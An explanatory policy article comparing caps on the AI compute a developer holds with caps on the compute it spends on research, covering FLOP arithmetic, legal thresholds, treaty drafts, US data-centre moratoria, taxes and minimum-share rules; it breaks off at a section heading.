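# Capping the AI compute a developer holds versus capping the compute it uses

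## What are installed compute and compute usage, and why limit either?

A compute cap limits the computing resources that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer may hold or use. Compute means computing power, and covers both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the calculations those chips carry out. Researchers have proposed caps to slow AI-driven research, meaning AI research in which AI systems do a large part of the work. A holding cap would limit installed compute, which is the AI computing capacity a developer owns, rents or otherwise controls at a given time. A usage cap would limit the computation a developer uses for a stated activity, such as one training run or all of its AI research. Most of these caps were still proposals in December 2026.

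The aim of limiting compute is usually called pacing, which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level of AI capability. Capping compute is one way to do that, and a cap on the hardware a developer holds works differently from a cap on how much it uses that hardware.

### A stock of chips and a flow of computation

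An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training or running it requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Each one is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. AI chips perform thousands of these operations in parallel, and a chip's speed is the number it can perform each second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens an amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed, and installed compute, meaning all the chips a developer holds, is the whole fleet of cars.

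Installed compute is a stock: an inspector could, in principle, count it on a single morning. Compute usage is a flow, and it has no size until someone names a period and an activity, such as all research between January and December. An identity links the two:

compute usage = peak FLOP/s of the chips × fraction of peak achieved × seconds × share given to the activity

The calculation includes the fraction of peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s (about the peak rate of an Nvidia H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training), could perform at most 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% of peak, it would perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP over the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year. If half of that goes to research, research usage is about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

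A holding cap limits only the number of chips a developer has and their speed. The developer can still increase its research usage by writing software that uses more of the chips' peak speed, or by moving chips from customers to research. Raising research's share of the compute from 30% to 60% doubles research usage without adding any chips. A usage cap limits the total compute used for research, but lets the developer buy as much hardware as it likes for everything else.

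The shares of a developer's compute add up to one, so whatever it adds to one activity must come from another or from idle chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model around this constraint, in which a laboratory splits a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, giving more compute to safety research delays new capabilities if the compute comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. This result follows from how Gan set up the model, not from observing any company, but it explains why people who want to slow capability research try to limit its share of compute instead of only asking for more safety spending.

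A developer can hold compute without owning it. OpenAI rents its capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as of 2026, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Measured by electrical power, that capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. A cap on owned chips would have missed nearly all of this growth. Some developers also rent from rivals. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. There is also much more compute left to rent. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute.

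### What a developer spends compute on

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases. Developers first run experiments, mostly smaller runs that test changes to the algorithms or the data. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A limit on the size of single training runs would therefore leave most of that work unrestricted. Lifland warns that if only the training runs have to wait, software improvements will keep accumulating unused, and capability could jump once a regulator approves the next run.

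Inference means running a trained model, either for customers (external inference) or for the developer itself (internal inference). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count evaluations, coding agents, and the practice attempts from which a model learns during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as internal inference. They put safeguard classifiers, models that check traffic for misuse, in a separate category. Research with minimal effect on capabilities, which would include much safety work, also has its own category, as does idle compute, which covers spare machines held ready, downtime, and new racks that have not started work.

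Whether training or inference uses more compute depends on whether one counts over a model's lifetime or over a single year at a company. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that inference can exceed training by several orders of magnitude over the life of a widely used model. In a single year, however, a fast-growing company can spend more on compute for research and development, which includes training, than on inference. Based on figures reported near the end of 2025, Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending that year at about $4.1 billion for research and development compute and about $2.7 billion for inference, which makes research and development about 60% of the two combined.

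Research compute is the part spent on making AI more capable: experiments, data generation, training, and the AI agents that help with these. Its boundary is not sharp. For instance, a company may later train on some of its customer traffic, which would otherwise look like external inference, so Dean and Larsen separate out that portion. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track what really improves capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that improves capabilities. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would be much simpler, but would leave companies no room to spend their remaining compute on safety or on serving the public.

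Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, included an estimate of how the company divided its compute from 13 to 20 July. Safety research took about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development. That total includes safety research, so it is slightly broader than research compute as defined above. Anthropic considered the 6% conservative, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The estimate left out work that served both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers. Anthropic also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a small share of compute does not necessarily mean a small effort.

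The same snapshot contained a figure of about 12%, and press accounts disagree on what it measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of research and development compute that went to AI-driven research, which would mean that such research still used a modest amount of compute in July. IT之家 gives it as the share of AI-driven research that was safety work. IT之家's version is probably right, since it was published within a day of the disclosure and is far more detailed. If so, the 12% doesn't show how much compute AI-driven research used, and it cannot serve as a baseline for a cap on that use.

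### Why research compute matters when AI does the research

AI research has always needed compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research labour and research compute as two inputs, each only as useful as the other allows. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and the compute is of little use until someone devises experiments worth running. When AI agents take over part of the labour, they need compute too. The same pool of chips then supplies both inputs, so chip time spent devising experiments is not available for running them.

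Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how agents built on the company's Claude models worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they recovered between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, so more of the same work would have required mainly more chip time.

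The worry about a loop arises because a better model does more or better research on the same chips. That research produces the next model sooner, and the next model then joins in the work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. IT之家, citing the September disclosure, reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though it did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Full recursive self-improvement would mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached this point, and that reaching it might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

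METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much the loop has already sped up research. Tadepalli reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more research compute, and that accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, hardware contributed more than METR estimated, and restricting it looks more attractive. But a cap would not be pointless even if METR is right, because AI labour also needs chips.

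### Caps and thresholds

The best-known compute figures in AI law are thresholds, which are easy to mistake for caps. A developer that exceeds a threshold may proceed but takes on additional duties, whereas a cap is a limit the developer may not exceed.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above that threshold must report critical safety incidents, and the largest of them must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also set a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order.

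The imaginary fleet of 100,000 chips would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about 29. It could do this repeatedly throughout the year without breaking either law, provided its owner met the duties. Both laws apply their thresholds to each model separately, and neither limits how many chips a developer holds or how much computation it uses for experiments.

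*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", because training compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities and a poorer one to its dangers. It also finds no agreed standard for what to count. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final run of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, whereas the AI Act also counts other activities meant to enhance the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Under a threshold, a counting mistake leads a developer to do unnecessary paperwork or skip paperwork it should have done, while under a cap the same mistake would determine whether the research may go ahead at all.

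### Why regulators look to compute

The general case for governing AI through its hardware predates the current argument about pacing. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that an authority can keep out of a user's hands, and people can count both the chips and the operations they perform. Large-scale AI work is also detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Supply is concentrated in a small number of firms that dominate chip design, fabrication, and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on. The paper already listed changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use of such control,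 although its co-authors disagreed about which uses would be desirable.

Most of these advantages belong to the hardware, so they help a holding cap more directly than a usage cap. A regulator can count operations, but to limit research it must also know what they were for, and it can't learn that from chip counts or electricity bills. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic's September disclosure nevertheless described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The claim is plausible but not very reassuring, since the other inputs are things like talent and good ideas, which are even harder to verify. Sastry and colleagues themselves listed several things that would weaken any control on compute: progress in algorithms and chips, specialised models that are dangerous despite needing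 little computation, and the incentive every restriction creates to get around it.

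## How would a cap on the compute a developer holds work?

A holding cap has to limit something officials can count, such as a company's total chips, the chips in a single cluster, the power and buildings that chips need, or the chips that factories produce and sell. Each choice leaves developers a different way to keep growing.

### Where to set the limit

The most direct version limits the total compute a company holds. A government might forbid any developer from holding more than 200,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different AI chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance. It could also set the limit in FLOP/s. A developer at the limit would have to retire old chips or give up rented ones before adding more. The rule works only if the regulator knows about all the compute the company controls.

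Capping the size of each cluster would be less work for the regulator than capping a developer's total compute. A cluster is a group of chips with fast enough connections to work together on one computation, and training a large model currently requires such connections. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes how hardware could enforce the cap. Each chip would carry a list of the chips it may connect to and would block all other connections. But a cap on cluster size doesn't limit how many clusters a developer runs. A developer could spread its smaller experiments over many permitted clusters and lose little, and experiments take up much of the compute used for research.

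A cruder way to cap a developer's compute is to limit the electricity its sites can draw. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt each, so a limit on a site's power also roughly limits its chips. A government can impose this limit through the permits and grid connections that data centres already need. It can also stop construction altogether, but existing data centres would keep running, and their owners could replace old chips with new ones that do more computation per watt.

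Governments could instead control the supply of chips through the few firms that dominate it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compared, two include caps on chip production and three include export controls on AI chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists compute supply as a possible target for American regulation, and mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government powers over industrial production, as a possible tool. However, a supply limit doesn't determine who gets the chips. If the richest laboratories outbid everyone else, they could keep growing while universities and start-ups went without.

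Tradable permits would have a similar problem. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, nations use compute cap-and-trade to hold growth to one doubling a year. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, doubts that cap-and-trade suits AI. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but a calculation in a frontier laboratory's research programme is not interchangeable with one at a start-up.

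### What holding has to include

A cap on the compute a developer holds has to count each chip towards whoever decides what runs on it. Developers such as OpenAI rent their chips, so a cap based on ownership would restrict the cloud company instead of the developer doing the research. When SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic, those chips should count towards Anthropic's total until the contract ends, and then towards SpaceX's again.

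To apply that rule, a regulator would need information from both cloud companies and their customers. Under a plan in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the custodian of AI hardware would report the total computation performed on it to a government agency. The same duty could cover holdings, so that the agency could compare a cloud company's list of customers with what those customers declare. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also include know-your-customer rules, which require cloud companies to identify their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. But ownership records are a poor substitute for customer information, because the owner of a rented chip is often not its user.

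The cap should probably apply to the largest amount of compute a developer holds on any day of the year, because a developer that rents by the hour could drop below the cap for an inspection and rent again the next morning. It should also cover chips in storage and racks that the developer has not yet switched on. Otherwise a developer could stockpile hardware and still comply.

A developer that buys access to another company's finished model is a harder case, because it controls no hardware but may be using the model to write its research code. Felipecalerof would count both compute and spending on such access towards research if the developer controls them and the results benefit its research. That test suits a usage cap, but it would make a holding cap depend on what the compute is for, which such a cap is supposed to avoid.

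felipecalerof warns that a limit on each company could also lead developers to split into several legal entities, and that a regulator would have to prevent this or add related entities together. The obvious method is to total the holdings of every entity under common control. This would catch a subsidiary but probably miss an independent contractor that runs experiments on its own chips and sells the results, or a joint venture that no partner controls.

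Adding entities together can also count too many chips. Google and Meta have AI laboratories, but they also use AI chips for many other products. If the cap covered the whole company, those other products would use up much of the allowance. If it covered only the laboratory, the regulator would have to decide which chips serve the laboratory, and the company could quickly change that by reassigning them. A cluster limit avoids most of these difficulties because it applies to chips in one place, whoever owns or rents them.

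### What the published proposals would limit

None of the best-known proposals caps a company's total compute. Their hardware figures apply to clusters or to running a model, and usually come with a separate limit on training FLOP.

The treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted sets no numerical limit on hardware. Its hardware provisions would only require member countries to report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", which the draft does not define numerically. The treaty would instead cap the compute used to develop each AI system at 10^24 FLOP, although the parties could revise that figure.

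Aguirre's essay sets two thresholds in FLOP/s. A cluster with high-speed connections that reaches the lower one, 10^18 FLOP/s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data about the cluster's activity and approve requests for more computation. Aguirre equates this speed with about 1,000 H100s running a model, or about 100 of the newer B200 chips, worth around $5 million. The higher threshold, 10^20 FLOP/s, is a hard limit on the rate at which computation goes into a model's outputs, not on the hardware a developer owns. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, it would stop a developer from running one AI system on more than about 100,000 H100s at full speed. The developer could own ten times that many chips, as long as it used them for separate systems.

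The strictest hardware rule is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary businesses. Aguirre's threshold for a governor's permission is about 60 times higher.

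The MIRI rule allows far larger clusters inside monitored facilities. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues let existing chips remain so that people could keep using current AI. A developer could keep all its chips by moving them into monitored facilities, but it would no longer be free to decide how to use them. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the draft's policies, which would limit the total across all countries.

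Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the thresholds in these proposals, and their numbers for Aguirre and MIRI match the originals. The "Miotti" column refers to *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, not to the treaty draft Miotti wrote with Wasil. It lists a training limit of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the treaty's. The table also puts Aguirre's limit on model outputs in the same row as the 10^19 FLOP/s limit from *A Narrow Path*, under the heading of processing speed, which makes Aguirre's limit look like a cap on cluster size.

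| Proposal | Hardware figure | What it binds | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty draft | None | Countries | They report large concentrations of hardware |
| *A Narrow Path*, as tabulated by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^17 FLOP/s; 10^19 FLOP/s | Processing speed | Licensing; prohibition |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^18 FLOP/s | A cluster | A remote governor must give permission |
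| Keep the Future Human | 10^20 FLOP/s | The outputs of a model | Prohibition |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | A cluster | The chips must be in a monitored facility |

### Chip allocations and data-centre moratoria

All of these are proposals. The nearest thing in law to a national holding cap was the US AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It left close allies largely unrestricted and gave most other countries a fixed allocation of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before most companies had to comply, so the allocations produced no evidence about whether such a system can be enforced. The allocations would not have slowed the leading American developers much anyway, because the rule did not limit how many chips a company could install inside the United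 States.

Data-centre moratoria are the nearest precedent now in force for such a cap. Most respond to worries about electricity bills, water and noise, and would slow AI research only as a side effect. The main exception is a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, an alert from the American law firm WilmerHale. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June, but neither has become law.

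States have gone further. Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium, which would have covered data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026 because it had no exemption for a project already under way at a former mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centres above 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order on 14 July, which became the country's first statewide moratorium.

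New York's order covers data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. The state's environmental agency must stop processing certain discretionary permits, but local permits are unaffected, so a project that needs none of those state permits can go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* and WilmerHale say the pause lasts one year, while Davis Wright Tremaine says it lasts until the state completes an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reports that a bill with stricter rules was still on its way to the governor in early December.

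Elsewhere the restrictions are mostly local. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) counted moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August, and more than 100 local governments with bans or other restrictions. It valued the projects these had blocked or delayed at $64 billion. Texas had also halted new data-centre connections to its grid pending an audit. In November, data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) reported that the votes for restrictions came from 10 states. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) noted that Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas, had called during the campaign for a moratorium until the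 legislature could meet.

Public support for limits on data centres is much stronger than for most ideas in AI governance, but the limits may not last. Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium and rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no power to zone land. Developers are also challenging moratoria in North Carolina and California. WilmerHale observes that many local governments treat a moratorium as a stopgap and lift it once they have permanent standards for noise, water and siting.

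Local moratoria are also weak because a developer refused in one state can build in another or rent capacity abroad without moving its researchers. Aguirre argues more generally that companies can usually get round a local ban by going elsewhere, which is why the essay treats prohibition as a matter for international agreement. The moratoria show that governments can block data centres, but not that doing so in one place limits any particular developer's compute.

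### Why limit hardware and not its use?

The argument for a holding cap is that it limits research without requiring a regulator to define research. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips can't perform more than about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, whether its owner describes the work as product development, safety testing or customer service. Under a usage cap, the regulator and the developer could dispute each of those descriptions. The regulator would need people inside the company who understood its work well enough to challenge its labels, though they would always know less about that work than the company did.

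A holding cap also covers activities that nobody thought to regulate. If developers find a new method of improving models that looks nothing like today's training, they will still need chips to use it. The bound is crude, but it doesn't go out of date each time a laboratory reorganises its research. (Better algorithms can still raise what a given stock of chips achieves.)

A holding cap is also easier to enforce because chips are physical objects. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that authorities could track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation and, as a last resort, shut down a monitored facility by cutting its power. A company can change how it uses its chips in an afternoon, but building a new data centre takes much longer, so a holding cap also limits how far a developer could pull ahead if it broke its promises.

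This last advantage depends on how low the cap is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft, which leaves existing chips in place, might let a country that abandoned the agreement move quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would also end many uses of AI that the drafters wanted to preserve.

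### Moving compute from customers to research

The most serious objection to a holding cap is that a developer can still speed up its research by switching chips from serving customers to research. Developers normally have a financial reason not to do this, because customers pay for much of the hardware, and a company that stopped serving them would lose revenue and perhaps its investors.

But a binding cap weakens that discouragement, because it stops a developer from buying more compute, which is one of the main uses of its revenue. A company that expected AI-driven research to put it far ahead of its rivals might accept a year of lost sales. The objection is therefore strongest in the situation that most worries supporters of pacing.

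One reply, suggested by the AI Futures Project, is to also require frontier companies to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to run models for outside customers. A developer capped at 100,000 chips could then use at most 30,000 for everything else, including research, whereas the cap alone would let it use all 100,000 for research. The cap would still matter, because under the minimum share alone, research compute could grow as fast as the company did.

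The floor requires some of the judgment that a holding cap otherwise avoids, because someone has to check that the customers are real. The AI Futures Project would give auditors extensive access inside the companies to do this. It also warns that a developer could arrange for an outside company to generate training data as a "customer" and then send the data back. Still, checking whether a customer is real is probably easier than judging whether an experiment advances capabilities, because a real customer pays bills and has its own reasons for using the model.

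### Harmless uses

A holding cap also restricts low-risk uses of AI. Felipecalerof makes this argument against data-centre moratoria, which restrict the deployment of AI as much as its training and research. Moratoria would slow the spread of less capable systems, which would delay their economic benefits and give institutions less chance to adapt before stronger systems arrive. They would also restrict specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and poses little of the risk that a slowdown is meant to address.

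The objection applies fully to a limit on construction or chip supply, which affects everybody who needs computing. A cap on individual companies could avoid much of the damage by applying only to a few frontier developers, and not to hospitals or universities. But Felipecalerof points out that capping only the leaders lets their followers catch up, which makes some risks worse.

Exemptions are another way to protect harmless uses, but those in New York's order would be badly suited to slowing AI research. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, which makes sense for a state worried about its electricity grid. A government worried about AI-driven research would want almost the reverse, limiting frontier laboratories' research clusters and exempting ordinary commercial services. To write such an exemption, it would again have to specify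 what each data centre is for.

Scher and colleagues accept this and have inspectors distinguish permitted from prohibited work inside monitored facilities. Their approach protects more of the harmless uses than a plain ceiling would, but it requires much closer supervision. Without that supervision, the developer chooses what to give up when compute becomes scarce. It could cut research first, but if it expects a larger reward from research, it will probably take chips from the harmless uses first.

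## How would a cap on the compute spent on AI research work?

The published proposals for usage caps would limit the compute used in a single training run, the compute a company uses for research in a year, or the share of its compute that goes to research. None of these limits was law in December 2026.

### Limits on a single training run

A per-run cap prohibits any training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and others sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP. They also report that *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay, which both prohibit runs above 10^27, would require licensing from 10^25 upwards.

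The limits differ by a factor of a thousand partly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose a low figure because they think setting the limit too high would do enormous harm. By their estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so their agreement would have prohibited both 2025 models.

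However, a per-run cap doesn't limit how many runs a developer does. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips, with half its time given to research, performs about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP of research a year. Dividing that total by the per-run limit gives the number of maximum-size runs the developer could do in a year.

| Limit per run | Proposals | Time for the research half of the fleet to reach it | Runs at the limit in a year |
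|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues; Miotti and Wasil's treaty draft | 14 hours | 630 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and others | 6 days | 63 |
| 10^27 FLOP | *A Narrow Path*; Keep the Future Human | 19 months | Less than one |

In every row, the developer can use all 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the strictest limit, it has to split the work into at least 630 runs. The loosest limit doesn't affect it, because a year of its research uses less compute than the limit allows for a single run.

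A per-run cap limits how large a model anyone can train, because many small runs don't produce the same model as one large run. But as Barnett (2025) notes, developers can also raise capabilities by finding more efficient algorithms, which they do mostly through smaller experiments. felipecalerof estimates that final runs use about 10% of research compute, though this estimate rests mainly on one laboratory in one year. A per-run cap would still slow some research, because certain methods work only at large scale. felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning would not have worked in a model as small as GPT-2, however much compute researchers had used to look for it.

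A developer could also split one model's training into several runs, stopping each just below the limit and starting the next from the saved model. To prevent this, a regulator would have to add up all the compute used to train a model, including any earlier model it was built from. Scher and colleagues' draft has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, meaning further training of an existing model. *A Narrow Path* would require a new licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities.

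The FLOP count is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that capabilities depend partly on the tools a model has in use, such as web search or a coding environment. A developer can improve these tools without any training. Epoch AI still sees advantages in compute-based rules, but thinks governments may need to reassess them periodically.

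Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training because they expect algorithms to keep improving under a per-run cap. Lifland adds that unused improvements could leak to other developers or to China while training runs wait for approval. A per-run cap is therefore better suited to delaying the largest models than to slowing research.

### A yearly limit on all of a company's research

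felipecalerof would limit the total directly. The central rule is a hard cap on the compute that each company may devote to research and development in a year, including failed runs. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each additional amount of research compute more expensive than the last, starting high enough to spare small companies. A per-run cap would serve as a backstop.

As an invented example of how the layers would fit together, suppose the hard cap is 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year. The first 10^26 is untaxed, the next 2 × 10^26 is taxed at 50% of the compute's cost, and the last 2 × 10^26 is taxed at 200%. A company that used its whole allowance would pay as much in tax as it paid for the compute. The hypothetical developer, which uses 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, would have to cut its research compute by about a fifth, however much tax it was willing to pay. If the per-run cap were 10^26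 FLOP, the developer could not use its whole allowance on one model.

The argument for both a cap and a tax comes from the economics of pollution. A cap is better if harm jumps once an activity passes some level, because it keeps the activity below that level. If harm grows smoothly, a tax is better because it discourages the least valuable activity first and lets the most valuable continue. felipecalerof would therefore use the cap for catastrophic risks, such as losing control of an AI system, and the tax for broader social harms that people could adapt to given more time.

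Caps and taxes also leave the regulator uncertain about different things. A regulator that wants no training run above 10^27 FLOP can prohibit such runs. To get the same result from a tax, it would have to guess what tax rate would deter every company. With a cap, the regulator knows how much research it is allowing but not how much the limit will cost the industry.

The tax would probably do little to slow AI-driven research at the leading companies, so most of the slowing would have to come from the hard cap. felipecalerof notes that taxes work badly if the companies willing to pay most are also the ones doing the most dangerous work. That seems likely here, since a company that expects automated research to put it far ahead of its rivals would pay a great deal to continue. Its willingness to pay would also rise as its methods improved, so the tax would slow it less each year. felipecalerof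 counts this partly as an advantage, because it relieves some of the pressure that builds up behind a fixed limit.

The per-run backstop guards against two problems. A cap on total research reduces capabilities mainly in the medium to long term, by slowing the discovery of better methods, so a company could still make a sudden advance by putting its whole allowance into one run. A company might also disguise research as customer service or some other activity, but a very large training run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

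Companies could earn a larger allowance by winning approval for a safety case, a structured argument that they can manage faster growth in capabilities. That would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety research, but the limit would then depend on the regulator's judgment of each argument. felipecalerof also concedes that limits on individual companies may not be enough, because companies learn from published research and from one another. Slowing the whole field might require a cap for the field as well.

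### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal would limit research indirectly, by combining the 70% minimum for outside customers with a second minimum. Frontier companies would also have to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research that they publish, or donate that compute to AI safety nonprofits. This would leave at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research. The group offers these percentages as examples and calls its proposals tentative.

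The two minimums amount to a 5% share cap, but they move the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. Under a maximum for research, a company gains by describing its research as something else, and the regulator has to show that the description is false. Under the minimums, the company has to show that its work belongs to a permitted category. If it can't, the work counts towards the remaining 5%, whatever its purpose.

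Safety research is harder to verify than customer service because the AI Futures Project expects that most research will probably mix safety and capability work. The group proposes requiring publication, so auditors would check that the company had published the code and results, and would not have to decide what the work was for. A company that used compute meant for safety research to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefits with all of its competitors.

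Publication could also make the safety research less useful, because a company that had to publish everything might keep its best code and newest methods out of safety experiments. Researchers would then learn less about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would allow pre-approved exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked. Even then it expects some leakage. In its modelling, the published safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them, which doubles the effective share.

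The 70% and 25% minimums also leave only 5% of a company's compute for everything else. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of a company's compute is idle and 4% runs safeguard classifiers. If the total included idle chips, a company with 7% idle could not meet both minimums. The AI Futures Project seems to leave idle chips out of the total, because it says a 100% minimum for customers would require a company to leave all its other compute idle. A regulator would still have to decide whether safeguard classifiers count as serving customers. If they don't, they would take up most of the remaining 5%.

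That 100% minimum would amount to a pause on improving capabilities, which the group suggests as a stopgap that a government could impose with little preparation. The company could not do any frontier training, but it could generate training data for use after the pause, and its human researchers could keep making its models cheaper to run.

The minimum share of compute for safety might not have to come from capability research. In one version of Gan's economic model, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Taking extra safety compute from customers, and more of it early on, lowers this to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result for the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. If this holds, a safety minimum could achieve most of the benefit without a research cap. But the result assumes a fixed limit on how much service customers can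 lose, and it depends on how quickly extra compute for safety research lowers risk, which nobody has measured well.

### A maximum share for capability research

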